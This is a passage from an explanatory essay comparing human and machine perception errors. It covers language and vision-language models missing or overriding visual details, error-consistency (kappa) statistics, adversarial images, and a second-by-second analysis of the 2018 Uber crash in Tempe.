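It is less clear that people who mistake a tool for a gun actually see a gun. A later experiment by Payne, described in Ohio State University's *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*, gave participants a second chance to answer without time pressure. On the first answer, they called tools guns about 15 percent of the time after a Black face and 11 percent after a white one. On the second, they did so less than 2 percent of the time after a Black face and about 3 percent after a white one. Most participants had therefore seen enough to answer correctly,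 and made their first errors by responding too soon. *Priors and prejudice*, a review, nonetheless treats stereotypes as expectations that alter perception itself, and Laukenmann writes in a dissertation that the effect replicates reliably but its mechanism remains in dispute.

For a police officer, a correction one second after firing comes too late. In a related laboratory task that is closer to that situation, people see armed and unarmed men and decide whether to "shoot". According to *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, participants decided to shoot armed Black men faster than armed white men. But Rivers notes that people's results on the two kinds of task correspond only weakly, so one can't replace the other.

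Some evidence on trained people comes from a study of American military cadets, described in *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*. The cadets fired faster and more accurately at armed men in traditional Arab clothing, but they were also more likely to mistake harmless objects for guns when men dressed this way held them. Cadets at a screen face no danger and don't hear a radio call describing a suspect, which could strengthen or correct their expectations. None of these experiments measures how often officers on patrol make this mistake.

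### Models given a narrow task

The nearest machine equivalent of missing the gorilla is a model leaving out something it could have reported. Shin tested this with 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four language models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

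In a test with images, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest X-rays and asked the models to count the pairs of ribs. Neither OpenAI model mentioned the star, while the Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, all four models reported the star in 79 to 96 percent of cases. The set had only 12 original images, and Shin later found that it contained two duplicate scenes and two images that weren't X-rays. Removing them did not change the direction of the results.

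Shin answers the objection that the models were following instructions by noting that instructions also cause the effect in people, who miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. This is a fair point about the cause, but the failures still differ. Viewers who missed the gorilla can't describe it when asked afterwards. Shin didn't ask the models afterwards, and their answers to the open question show only that the information was available to them. Shin accepts that the mechanism probably differs, because a transformer has no human-like limit on how much it can attend to at once. In a transformer, "attention" is the name of a calculation that weights some parts of the input more than others.

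A collapsed lung left out of a report goes untreated, whatever the reason for the omission. Such omissions may be easier to correct in a machine than in a person. In a test with 24 cases, a second model with an open-ended instruction caught every finding that the first had left out. A hospital can run that check on every scan, whereas a radiologist who looks at a scan again remembers the first reading.

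An ordinary detector has a stricter version of this problem. It can't identify a gorilla of any size if its list of categories doesn't include gorillas, even though it processes the whole image in every frame, whether or not it is counting pedestrians.

### Models that give the usual answer

Vision-language models also sometimes answer from facts they have learned about the world instead of from the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by altering pictures of familiar things. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals) and asked five leading models to count the legs. They also gave 78 people the same task and showed each person the pictures for a set time.

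| Observer | Correct, normal animals (%) | Correct, altered animals (%) | Gave the usual number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 93 | 50 | 34 |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 99 | 70 | 18 |
| People, 1 second | 98 | 83 | 14 |
| People, 2 seconds | 100 | 94 | 5 |
| Five models, average | 100 | 2 | 94 |

The errors in the first row resemble human errors of expectation. People who saw the picture for a fifth of a second also gave the usual number about a third of the time, because they had seen a dog but had no time to count. Giving them two seconds nearly eliminated the error. The models, however, had the picture available the whole time they were answering.

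Across seven kinds of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, the models averaged 17 percent accuracy. On classic optical illusions, they were right 78 percent of the time with the original drawings and 24 percent after Vo and colleagues changed them to make the famous answer wrong. A high score on the originals can therefore come from remembering the illusion. The newer GPT-5 reached 31 percent across the seven kinds, but only 5 percent on legs.

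Telling the five models to double-check improved their results by under three percentage points, far less than asking for a second look helped people with the guns and tools. Even with the normal and altered animals side by side, the models detected a difference in the number of legs only 12 percent of the time. When asked how confident they were, two of the models gave an average of 91 percent.

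To find where the information gets lost, Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95 percent of the time, while the full model scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. They conclude that the encoder registers the extra leg and the language model overrides it. This is plausible, but the classifier, unlike the full model, had been trained on thousands of such pictures. It may also have picked up traces of editing, because an image generator had added the fifth leg.

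Newer models do better but have the same weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6 percent on normal pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse. The questions offered four choices, which makes the scores look better than those in the leg-counting test.

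On altered pictures, 77 percent of the models' errors were the usual count. Wrong answers would have been more varied if the models were just bad at counting. The models were also worse at noticing removed parts than added ones, giving the usual count 64 to 67 percent of the time when a part was removed and 22 to 36 percent when there were extra parts. This is a problem for safety inspection, which often has to detect a missing part, such as a wheel nut or a guard rail.

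Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points. Longer reasoning may do little because the model relies less on the image as it goes on. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found this pattern in one reasoning model, Kimi-VL, which gave increasing weight to its own text instead.

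Too little weight on the image can't fully explain these errors. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave less weight to the relevant parts of an image when they failed, but Vo and colleagues show a Qwen model that gave strong weight to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered that there were four.

Different training helps more. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion adjustable weights, marks the position of each item before counting, and it gave the right count for 74 percent of the altered animals. Giving the usual answer is therefore a tendency of particular models rather than a limit on what such systems can detect.

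*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews studies in which models that answer questions tend to neglect the image, while models that control robots tend to neglect the instruction. Removing the instruction barely changed one robot model's success on a set of tasks. A simple explanation is that the scene alone was usually enough to predict the right movement in training. It would be misleading to say that these robots "expect" a task in the way a driver expects an empty road.

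### Objects outside their usual setting

A model also learns which things appear together, and this can make it miss an object in an unusual place. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 times as likely as a post to produce a particular blurred upright shape. On a city pavement with equal numbers of each, the probability that the shape is a pedestrian is 20/21, or 95 percent. On a motorway with 1,000 posts for every pedestrian, it is 20/1,020, or 2 percent. A detector that had learned these frequencies and reported a pedestrian whenever the probability was above 50 percent would report the person on the pavement but miss the same person on the motorway.

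This is the same arithmetic as in the baggage example, and the comparison between people and machines holds well here. Both make fewer errors overall by relying on what is usual, but more errors when something unusual happens. However, a screener's threshold can drift during a quiet shift, while a model with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image even after a thousand empty ones. The model learned what is rare from its training images, so its expectations stay wrong if the camera moves to a place where pedestrians do walk along the motorway.

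Experiments support parts of this account, such as the mislabelling of objects in unfamiliar settings that Zhang and colleagues found. Vo and colleagues describe a study in which Ye-Bin and colleagues tested for the opposite error. They removed common objects from their usual scenes and found that vision-language models often said the objects were still there. Such a model could report a kettle that is missing from a kitchen or, more seriously, a stop sign that has been stolen from a junction.

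An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per square followed a regular pattern, except in one square. The models counted the marks in that square correctly 22 percent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern around it. The models could not have memorised these grids, because Vo and colleagues invented them.

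Some of these errors occur because the model never receives the visual detail it needs. *InCue* (2026), which tests a way of directing a model towards the relevant part of an image, reports failures on very small objects, where the detail was lost before it reached the language model. The model then has only expectation to go on, much like a person who sees a dog for a fifth of a second. A sharper image or a closer crop could fix that error. The paper also reports failures in which the model still defaulted to red for a fire hydrant or white for a tablecloth. A better image would do little for a model that already has a clear view of a yellow hydrant and describes it as red.

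## Whether people and machines err on the same images

A person who glances at an altered picture of a dog and a model with no time limit can both report four legs when there are five. One shared error is weak evidence of how often people and models err on the same images, and accuracy scores don't measure this. Suppose a driver and a classifier each name the main object correctly in 80 of 100 street photographs. They might fail on the same 20, so that neither could correct the other, or on two sets of 20 with no overlap, so that at least one of them is right every time.

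### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency, or κ (kappa). They adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to compare people who label the same items:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means that both observers are right about an image or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

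p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

For the driver and the classifier, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose they share 7 errors. Each makes 13 errors that the other doesn't, which leaves 67 photographs that both get right. Observed agreement is (67 + 7) ÷ 100 = 0.74, and κ is 0.06 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.19. The table shows how κ changes with the number of shared errors.

| Shared errors | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
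|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 7 | 67 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Subtracting the expected agreement matters most when both observers are accurate. Two observers who are each right on 95 of 100 images agree on at least 90 of them, even if they share no errors.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the overlap. For example, κ would be 0.19 if the classifier copied the driver's answers on 19 of 100 photographs and answered the other 81 independently.

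That reading is unreliable when the accuracies differ. If the classifier is right on 95 photographs and the driver on 80, their errors overlap most when all five of the classifier's errors are among the driver's 20. Even then, κ is only 0.35. If the classifier makes no errors, κ is 0 whichever photographs the driver gets wrong. A low κ can therefore mean that a model fails on different images from people, or just that it fails less often.

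### Matching wrong answers

Two observers can both misclassify a picture of a cyclist but give different answers, such as "pedestrian" and "motorcycle". κ treats this the same as if both had answered "pedestrian". *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement to distinguish these cases. It uses the analogy of an exam, where the wrong answers two students share may reveal how they reached them.

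The measure uses only the images that both observers get wrong:

misclassification agreement = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ (1 − expected matches)

Suppose the seven photographs that both the driver and the classifier got wrong all show cyclists. Each observer calls four of them pedestrians and three of them motorcycles, and the two give the same answer on five. The observed match rate is 5/7, or 0.714. The rate expected by chance is (4/7)² + (3/7)², or 0.510, which is high because the observers use only two wrong labels. Misclassification agreement is about 0.42. This figure rests on only seven photographs, and more accurate observers would leave fewer images to compare.

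### Networks that resembled one another

In the 2020 study, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen convolutional networks with people who saw the same pictures, each for a fifth of a second. Ten people classified the cue-conflict hybrids, the line drawings and the silhouettes, and two classified ordinary photographs. The table gives the average κ.

| Pictures | Two people | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
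| Cue-conflict hybrids | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Line drawings | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 |

On every set of images, two networks' errors were more alike than two people's. The most similar pair, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, had a κ of 0.79, even though they have 121 and 18 layers, connected quite differently. Combining such networks would therefore correct fewer errors than an engineer might hope.

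κ between a person and a network was close to zero for the hybrids and the line drawings, and newer designs did not raise it. On the hybrids, κ with people was 0.07 for ResNet-50 and 0.08 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, also had a κ of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

These low values exaggerate the difference between people and networks, because the two weren't equally accurate. On silhouettes, people were right 75 percent of the time and the networks 54 percent on average. With those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.56, even if a network gets every silhouette wrong that a person gets wrong. The limit may be far lower for the hybrids, because Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had already found that such networks usually classify them by texture. If the shape counts as the right answer, and people are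 right on 80 percent of the hybrids and a network on 20 percent, κ can't exceed 0.12. The near-zero result for the hybrids may therefore add little to that earlier finding.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise or blur. They also tested 52 models, including vision transformers and CLIP. They showed the same images to several people so that they could compare answers image by image, which an earlier data set didn't allow because each person had seen different images.

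The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but the people had only a fifth of a second to look at each image. The biggest gains came from larger training collections rather than newer designs, and in many cases larger collections also made the models' errors more like people's. The errors still differed substantially from people's, however, and most models tended to err on the same images as one another, even when one had learned from labelled images and another from unlabelled ones.

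### A scale of difficulty based on people

An average over many distortions mixes pictures that nearly everyone can recognise with pictures that nobody can. If a picture is blurred into a grey smear, the person and the machine are both guessing, and comparing their errors reveals nothing about how they see. The distortion settings can't be used to sort the pictures by difficulty, because there is no obvious way to say how much blur is as hard to see through as a given amount of noise.

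Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put all the distortions on one scale by asking how much each reduces human accuracy. They first convert an accuracy *a* into a logit, ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100 percent. Then

difficulty score = (average logit with distortion − average logit without) ÷ standard deviation without

For undistorted pictures, the average logit was 2.14 (about 89 percent correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut human accuracy to 50 percent, a logit of 0, would score (0 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28, or about −7.6. More negative scores mean harder pictures.

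Xu and colleagues applied this scale to the human answers from the 2021 study, using 14 of its 17 types of distortion. With a statistical model, they sorted the results into four groups, which can be called easy, moderate, hard and unrecognisable. People did no better than chance in the last group, so the researchers left it out when they ranked the vision models. The difficulty of a distortion predicted the pattern of people's errors better than its type did.

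One study tested 31 models and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. On moderately hard pictures, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On hard pictures, vision-language models and transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks, whose agreement with people (κ) fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and results both support the order given here.) No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

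Misclassification agreement showed, as κ had not, that people often gave the same wrong answer when pictures were moderately distorted, as if each picture resembled one particular object. As the pictures got harder, people still failed on some of the same images, but their answers varied more. Low contrast was an extreme case, in which people agreed strongly about which faint pictures they could recognise but hardly at all about what the others showed.

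The ranking may not reflect model design alone, because the families also differed in training data. The vision-language models in this study were mostly versions of CLIP, while all the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, a far smaller collection than CLIP's. The 2021 study had already linked larger collections to errors more like people's. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of design and training. All 31 models are also fairly old, and none is a large conversational model of the kind that now answers questions about pictures.

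### Blurring the picture

A model's errors can become more like people's without any change to the model. Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37. They report an average of 0.43 for two people on the same images, so blurring closed more than half of the gap. Almost every model they tried improved somewhat, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

Their experiment also undermined a popular explanation for why Imagen, a program that generates pictures from text, makes human-like errors. Imagen had held the record for such errors when researchers used it as a classifier, with a κ of 0.31, and some of them thought that learning to generate images had made it see more like a person. But Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures the same way for an ordinary OpenCLIP classifier, its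 κ rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's. A filter that they fitted to maximise κ reached 0.38, but they fitted it on the test images, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

The blurred pictures raised κ but reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the same as people's. The match in average accuracy can't by itself explain the rise, because κ could be as high as 0.84 even with accuracies of 72 and 78 percent. But averages can hide larger mismatches within particular distortions, so equal accuracy may explain part of the rise.

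Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest κ with people that any model could reach on these images is 0.67, for a model that is right 67 percent of the time. Above that accuracy, the highest possible κ falls as accuracy rises, and it reaches zero for a perfect model. In a car, accuracy matters more than resemblance to people, so blurring a camera's images just to make its errors more like human ones is not justified.

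In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea that learning to generate images helps. Earlier comparisons had used models that also differed in size, design and training data, so the team trained eleven networks of one design and varied only the balance between learning to name the category of a picture and learning what pictures generally look like. On distorted images, the networks trained with a mixture of both goals had a higher κ than those at either extreme, but a lower κ than Imagen.

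The best balance depended on the test. Networks that leaned towards naming categories came closest to using the same parts of a picture as people do, while those that leaned the other way came closest to reproducing how people's answers divide on ambiguous pictures. So a model can be human-like in one respect and not in another. The paper also reports a κ of 0.39 for two people, rather than 0.43, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths.

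### Images altered to mislead a model

Three experiments found that image changes that mislead a model can also mislead people to some extent. However, the photograph of a cat that a classifier labelled guacamole still looked like a cat to people.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The alterations were designed to mislead networks, and they shifted people's answers in the same direction. The design depended on the short viewing time, so the result applies to a glance rather than a careful look.

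Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, removed the time pressure and instead asked people to guess which of two labels a machine had given to a picture. Some of the pictures looked like meaningless patterns. In the first experiment, people picked the machine's label about three-quarters of the time, so the machine's answers weren't arbitrary. People didn't necessarily see the object the machine named, because a person can decide that a pattern of black and yellow stripes is more like a school bus than a banjo without mistaking it for either.

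In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of its 255 brightness steps.

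People and networks are therefore both somewhat sensitive to these changes, but networks are affected far more. An alteration that makes a network switch to a different answer with high confidence may only influence which option a person picks when forced to choose. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a driver with a clear view would misread a stop sign because of a faint pattern on it.

Training a model to withstand such changes doesn't make its other errors more like people's, either. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained this way. The stronger this training was, the less accurate the network was on randomly damaged images. Turning a picture on its side cut accuracy by 50 percent.

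### From similar errors to similar processing

Two observers can err on the same images and still process them differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give an example from computing, where two programs can sort a list by quite different methods and always produce the same result.

Difficulty alone can also produce a high κ. Suppose 40 of 100 street photographs are foggy. A driver and a classifier each get all the clear photographs right and, independently of each other, half of the foggy ones. Each is right on 80 photographs, as before. They will share about 10 errors by chance, so the fog alone gives a κ of 0.38, as high as for two people looking at ordinary photographs. The 2021 study therefore calculated κ separately for each strength of each distortion before averaging, although pictures with the same amount of blur can still differ in difficulty.

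A κ of zero also doesn't prove that two observers use different strategies, although Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann claim it does. Two copies of one network could receive images from two cameras, one with a clean lens and one with a dirty lens. If the copy with the clean lens makes no errors, κ is zero, even though both copies process their images in the same way. The blurring experiment supports this point with real data, since a model's κ with people rose by a third when only its input changed.

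A comparison can also mislead if its test images were chosen at the point where one side fails. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a study in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. The last small reduction could cut the share of people who were right from, say, 90 to 20 percent. The average drop was 71 percentage points for people and 14 for machines, and the researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack. But they had selected the pictures at the point where people fail. When other researchers selected pictures at the point where a network fails, the network had the larger drop. In the same way, a manufacturer that compares drivers with its detector only on images the detector got wrong would make the drivers look better than they are.

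Even where models do err like people, researchers disagree about whether this is useful. Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable and that people will find its failures more acceptable. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that such a model can also reproduce human biases and overconfidence, and that resemblance does not guarantee safety. Both may be right in different situations. A pedestrian may find it easier to anticipate a car that fails in thick fog than one that fails on a particular pattern of coat. But a person checking the model's output will miss any mistakes that they would make themselves.

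### How far chance can move κ

The κ of 0.19 for the driver and the classifier is only weak evidence that their errors are connected, because it comes from 100 photographs, on which they shared seven errors instead of the expected four. If their errors were unrelated, they would still share seven or more about 6 percent of the time. With 1,000 photographs and the same proportions, they would share 70 errors instead of the expected 40, which would almost never happen by chance.

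Many published values of κ came without any measure of this uncertainty. Klein and colleagues measured it by bootstrapping, which means drawing images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results shows how much κ depends on which images were in the test. In simulations with 400 images, that range was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and models that the 2021 study reported.

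That study averaged over many sets of images, so its overall figures are steadier than any single κ. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed it, people still resembled one another more than any model resembled them. The ranking of the 52 models was less certain, because every model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours. About 94 percent of pairs of models kept their order from one recalculation to the next. A model near the top therefore does differ from one near the bottom, but a difference of one or two places is not meaningful. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, a version of CLIP came first for error consistency, and any of the other nine models in the top ten could have been second.

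Xu and colleagues rank whole families of models, which is more reliable than comparing single models. But they rely on the same human answers, with only four people for each distortion setting. They also count four versions of VGG as separate models, although these versions probably make similar errors.

To compare people's errors with a machine's, Klein and colleagues recommend showing each observer at least 1,000 images, hard enough that accuracy is around 75 percent and never above 90. Few products on sale would make enough errors on everyday images to stay under that limit. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time makes only about ten errors in 1,000 images, too few to compare with a person's. Researchers therefore have to make the images harder, and the overlap between human and machine errors on those images may differ from the overlap on everyday ones.

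## How a recognition error becomes a driving error

A laboratory test ends once the classifier has given one answer for each picture. A car's software processes new images many times a second, and a wrong answer about one of them must pass through several more stages before the car does anything dangerous. Each stage can correct the error or make it worse.

### From detection to braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, and its detector processes ten images a second. If the detector misses a cyclist in one image, the car travels only two metres before the next one, in which the detector will probably find him. But if the cyclist's score stays just below the detection threshold for three seconds, the car travels 60 metres without detecting him.

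A tracker links the detections of one object in successive images and estimates its speed and direction. When a detection is missing, the tracker can estimate the cyclist's position from his last known speed, so a short gap does no harm. The same method can also keep a false alarm in the track after the detector has stopped reporting it. Some trackers wait for several detections before accepting a new object. Waiting for the third image filters out brief false alarms, but it delays the response to a real pedestrian by 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels four metres.

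The next stage predicts where each object will be in a few seconds. If it only extends the object's measured movement, mislabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian hardly matters. If it relies on typical behaviour for each category, the same error can lead it to predict the wrong path.

The planner can reduce the effect of recognition errors by leaving plenty of room and slowing down for anything the software can't identify. But it can also increase their effect, since a small error in the cyclist's position may change the plan from waiting behind him to overtaking.

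The brakes are the last chance to make up for a late recognition. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the braking itself takes 29 metres, and every half-second of delay adds ten. If the car has exactly enough room to stop and starts braking half a second late, it reaches the obstacle at 43 km/h.

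### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. Uber had built the car by adding its own driving software and sensors to a Volvo XC90. The sensors included lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

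The table draws on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The distances were calculated by summing the recorded speeds over time, and they are within about three metres of the two distances the NTSB gives. The last column shows how hard the car would have had to brake, steadily from each moment, to stop just short of the woman.

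| Time to impact | Speed | Distance left | Category | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | 110 m | vehicle | none | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | 102 m | other | stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | 82 m | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | 76 m | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.6 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | 74 to 52 m | vehicle or other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane | 2.7 to 3.9 m/s² |
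| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | 50 m | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | 48 m | bicycle | along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | 28 m | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | 4 m | bicycle | in the car's lane | impossible |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until the end, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it could not calculate her movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a category lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a bicycle normally would.

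At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her during that second. The car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres in that time.

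When the second was over, the software calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The operator looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact, and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

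### Why the wrong category was fatal

A system that misclassified the woman but kept an accurate record of her positions would still have had good evidence of where she was going. She crossed roughly nine metres of road in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. In the 1.4 seconds after the first detection, she moved more than two metres towards the car's lane. A tracker could have used those positions to extend her path into the lane without identifying her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or anything else.

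Uber's software also didn't predict that a pedestrian would cross there unless the person's observed movement indicated it and the software continued to classify them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators reported people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators to watch for them.

The braking rules then took up most of the time left to brake. The next table shows the estimated result of starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with 22.3 metres left. The estimate ignores the gentle slowing the car had already begun for a planned turn.

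| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s² per second | 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s² per second | 37 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once, about the most the road allowed | stops with less than 2 m to spare |

The last row is an ideal case, since a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the spare distance. The second row shows that even without the one-second wait, the slow build-up of braking would have made an emergency stop almost useless. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so it had to start braking more than two seconds before impact.

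Uber set these limits because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Like raising a detector's threshold, the one-second wait reduced false alarms but made misses more likely, and waiting was more dangerous the faster the car was going. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

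The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In those 17, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so it did not have to stop. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

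An attentive driver would probably have done better too. The NTSB found that the operator had a clear line of sight to the woman for at least 5.6 seconds before the crash. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 9 m/s², the car needs about 52 metres to stop, which leaves the driver nearly three seconds to notice her. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

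Uber later reran the crash in simulation with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But this version kept an object's history when its category changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere and classified her correctly, so the simulation can't show which change mattered most.

### Modelling errors instead of images

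Engineers can't wait for crashes to learn which sequences of errors are dangerous, and realistic simulated images are expensive to produce. A perception error model avoids the images. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write it as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true scene and ε is the error added by the sensors and the recognition software. A simulator already has the true scene, so it only needs to add errors with realistic statistics and pass the result to the planner.

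Yan and colleagues model two kinds of error: measurement noise and missed detections. Measurement noise is random error in quantities such as the distance to the car in front. They model missed detections with a Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object depends on whether it was missed a moment earlier. This dependence matters because misses tend to come in runs, for example while a lorry hides a cyclist.

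Suppose a detector has a 2 percent chance of missing a cyclist if it found him in the previous image, but a 90 percent chance if it missed him. Over time, it misses him in one image in six, and an average run of misses lasts ten images. At ten images a second, that is one second, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres. If a detector had the same recall but its misses were independent, an average run would last 1.2 images, or 2.4 metres of travel, and runs would rarely last a full second.

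A car's response to an error also changes what its sensors measure next. If the software overestimates the gap to the car in front, it speeds up and the real gap shrinks. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small error may therefore grow over time. The paper adds a third kind of error, a limited bias, which occurs for example when a sensor always reads slightly too far. It then derives conditions under which a car's average squared deviation from its intended position or speed stays below a fixed limit. If those conditions do not hold, the car may not settle.

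A limit on the average is weaker than a guarantee against collisions, since a car that usually keeps a perfect gap can still have a rare, large error. Both studies also use simplified equations of motion and demonstrate their methods on the task of following another car. An error model can only reproduce the kinds of error its designers include. A model with only noise and missed detections would not have produced the Tempe crash, in which the system located the woman but kept changing her category.

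### Comparing the plans

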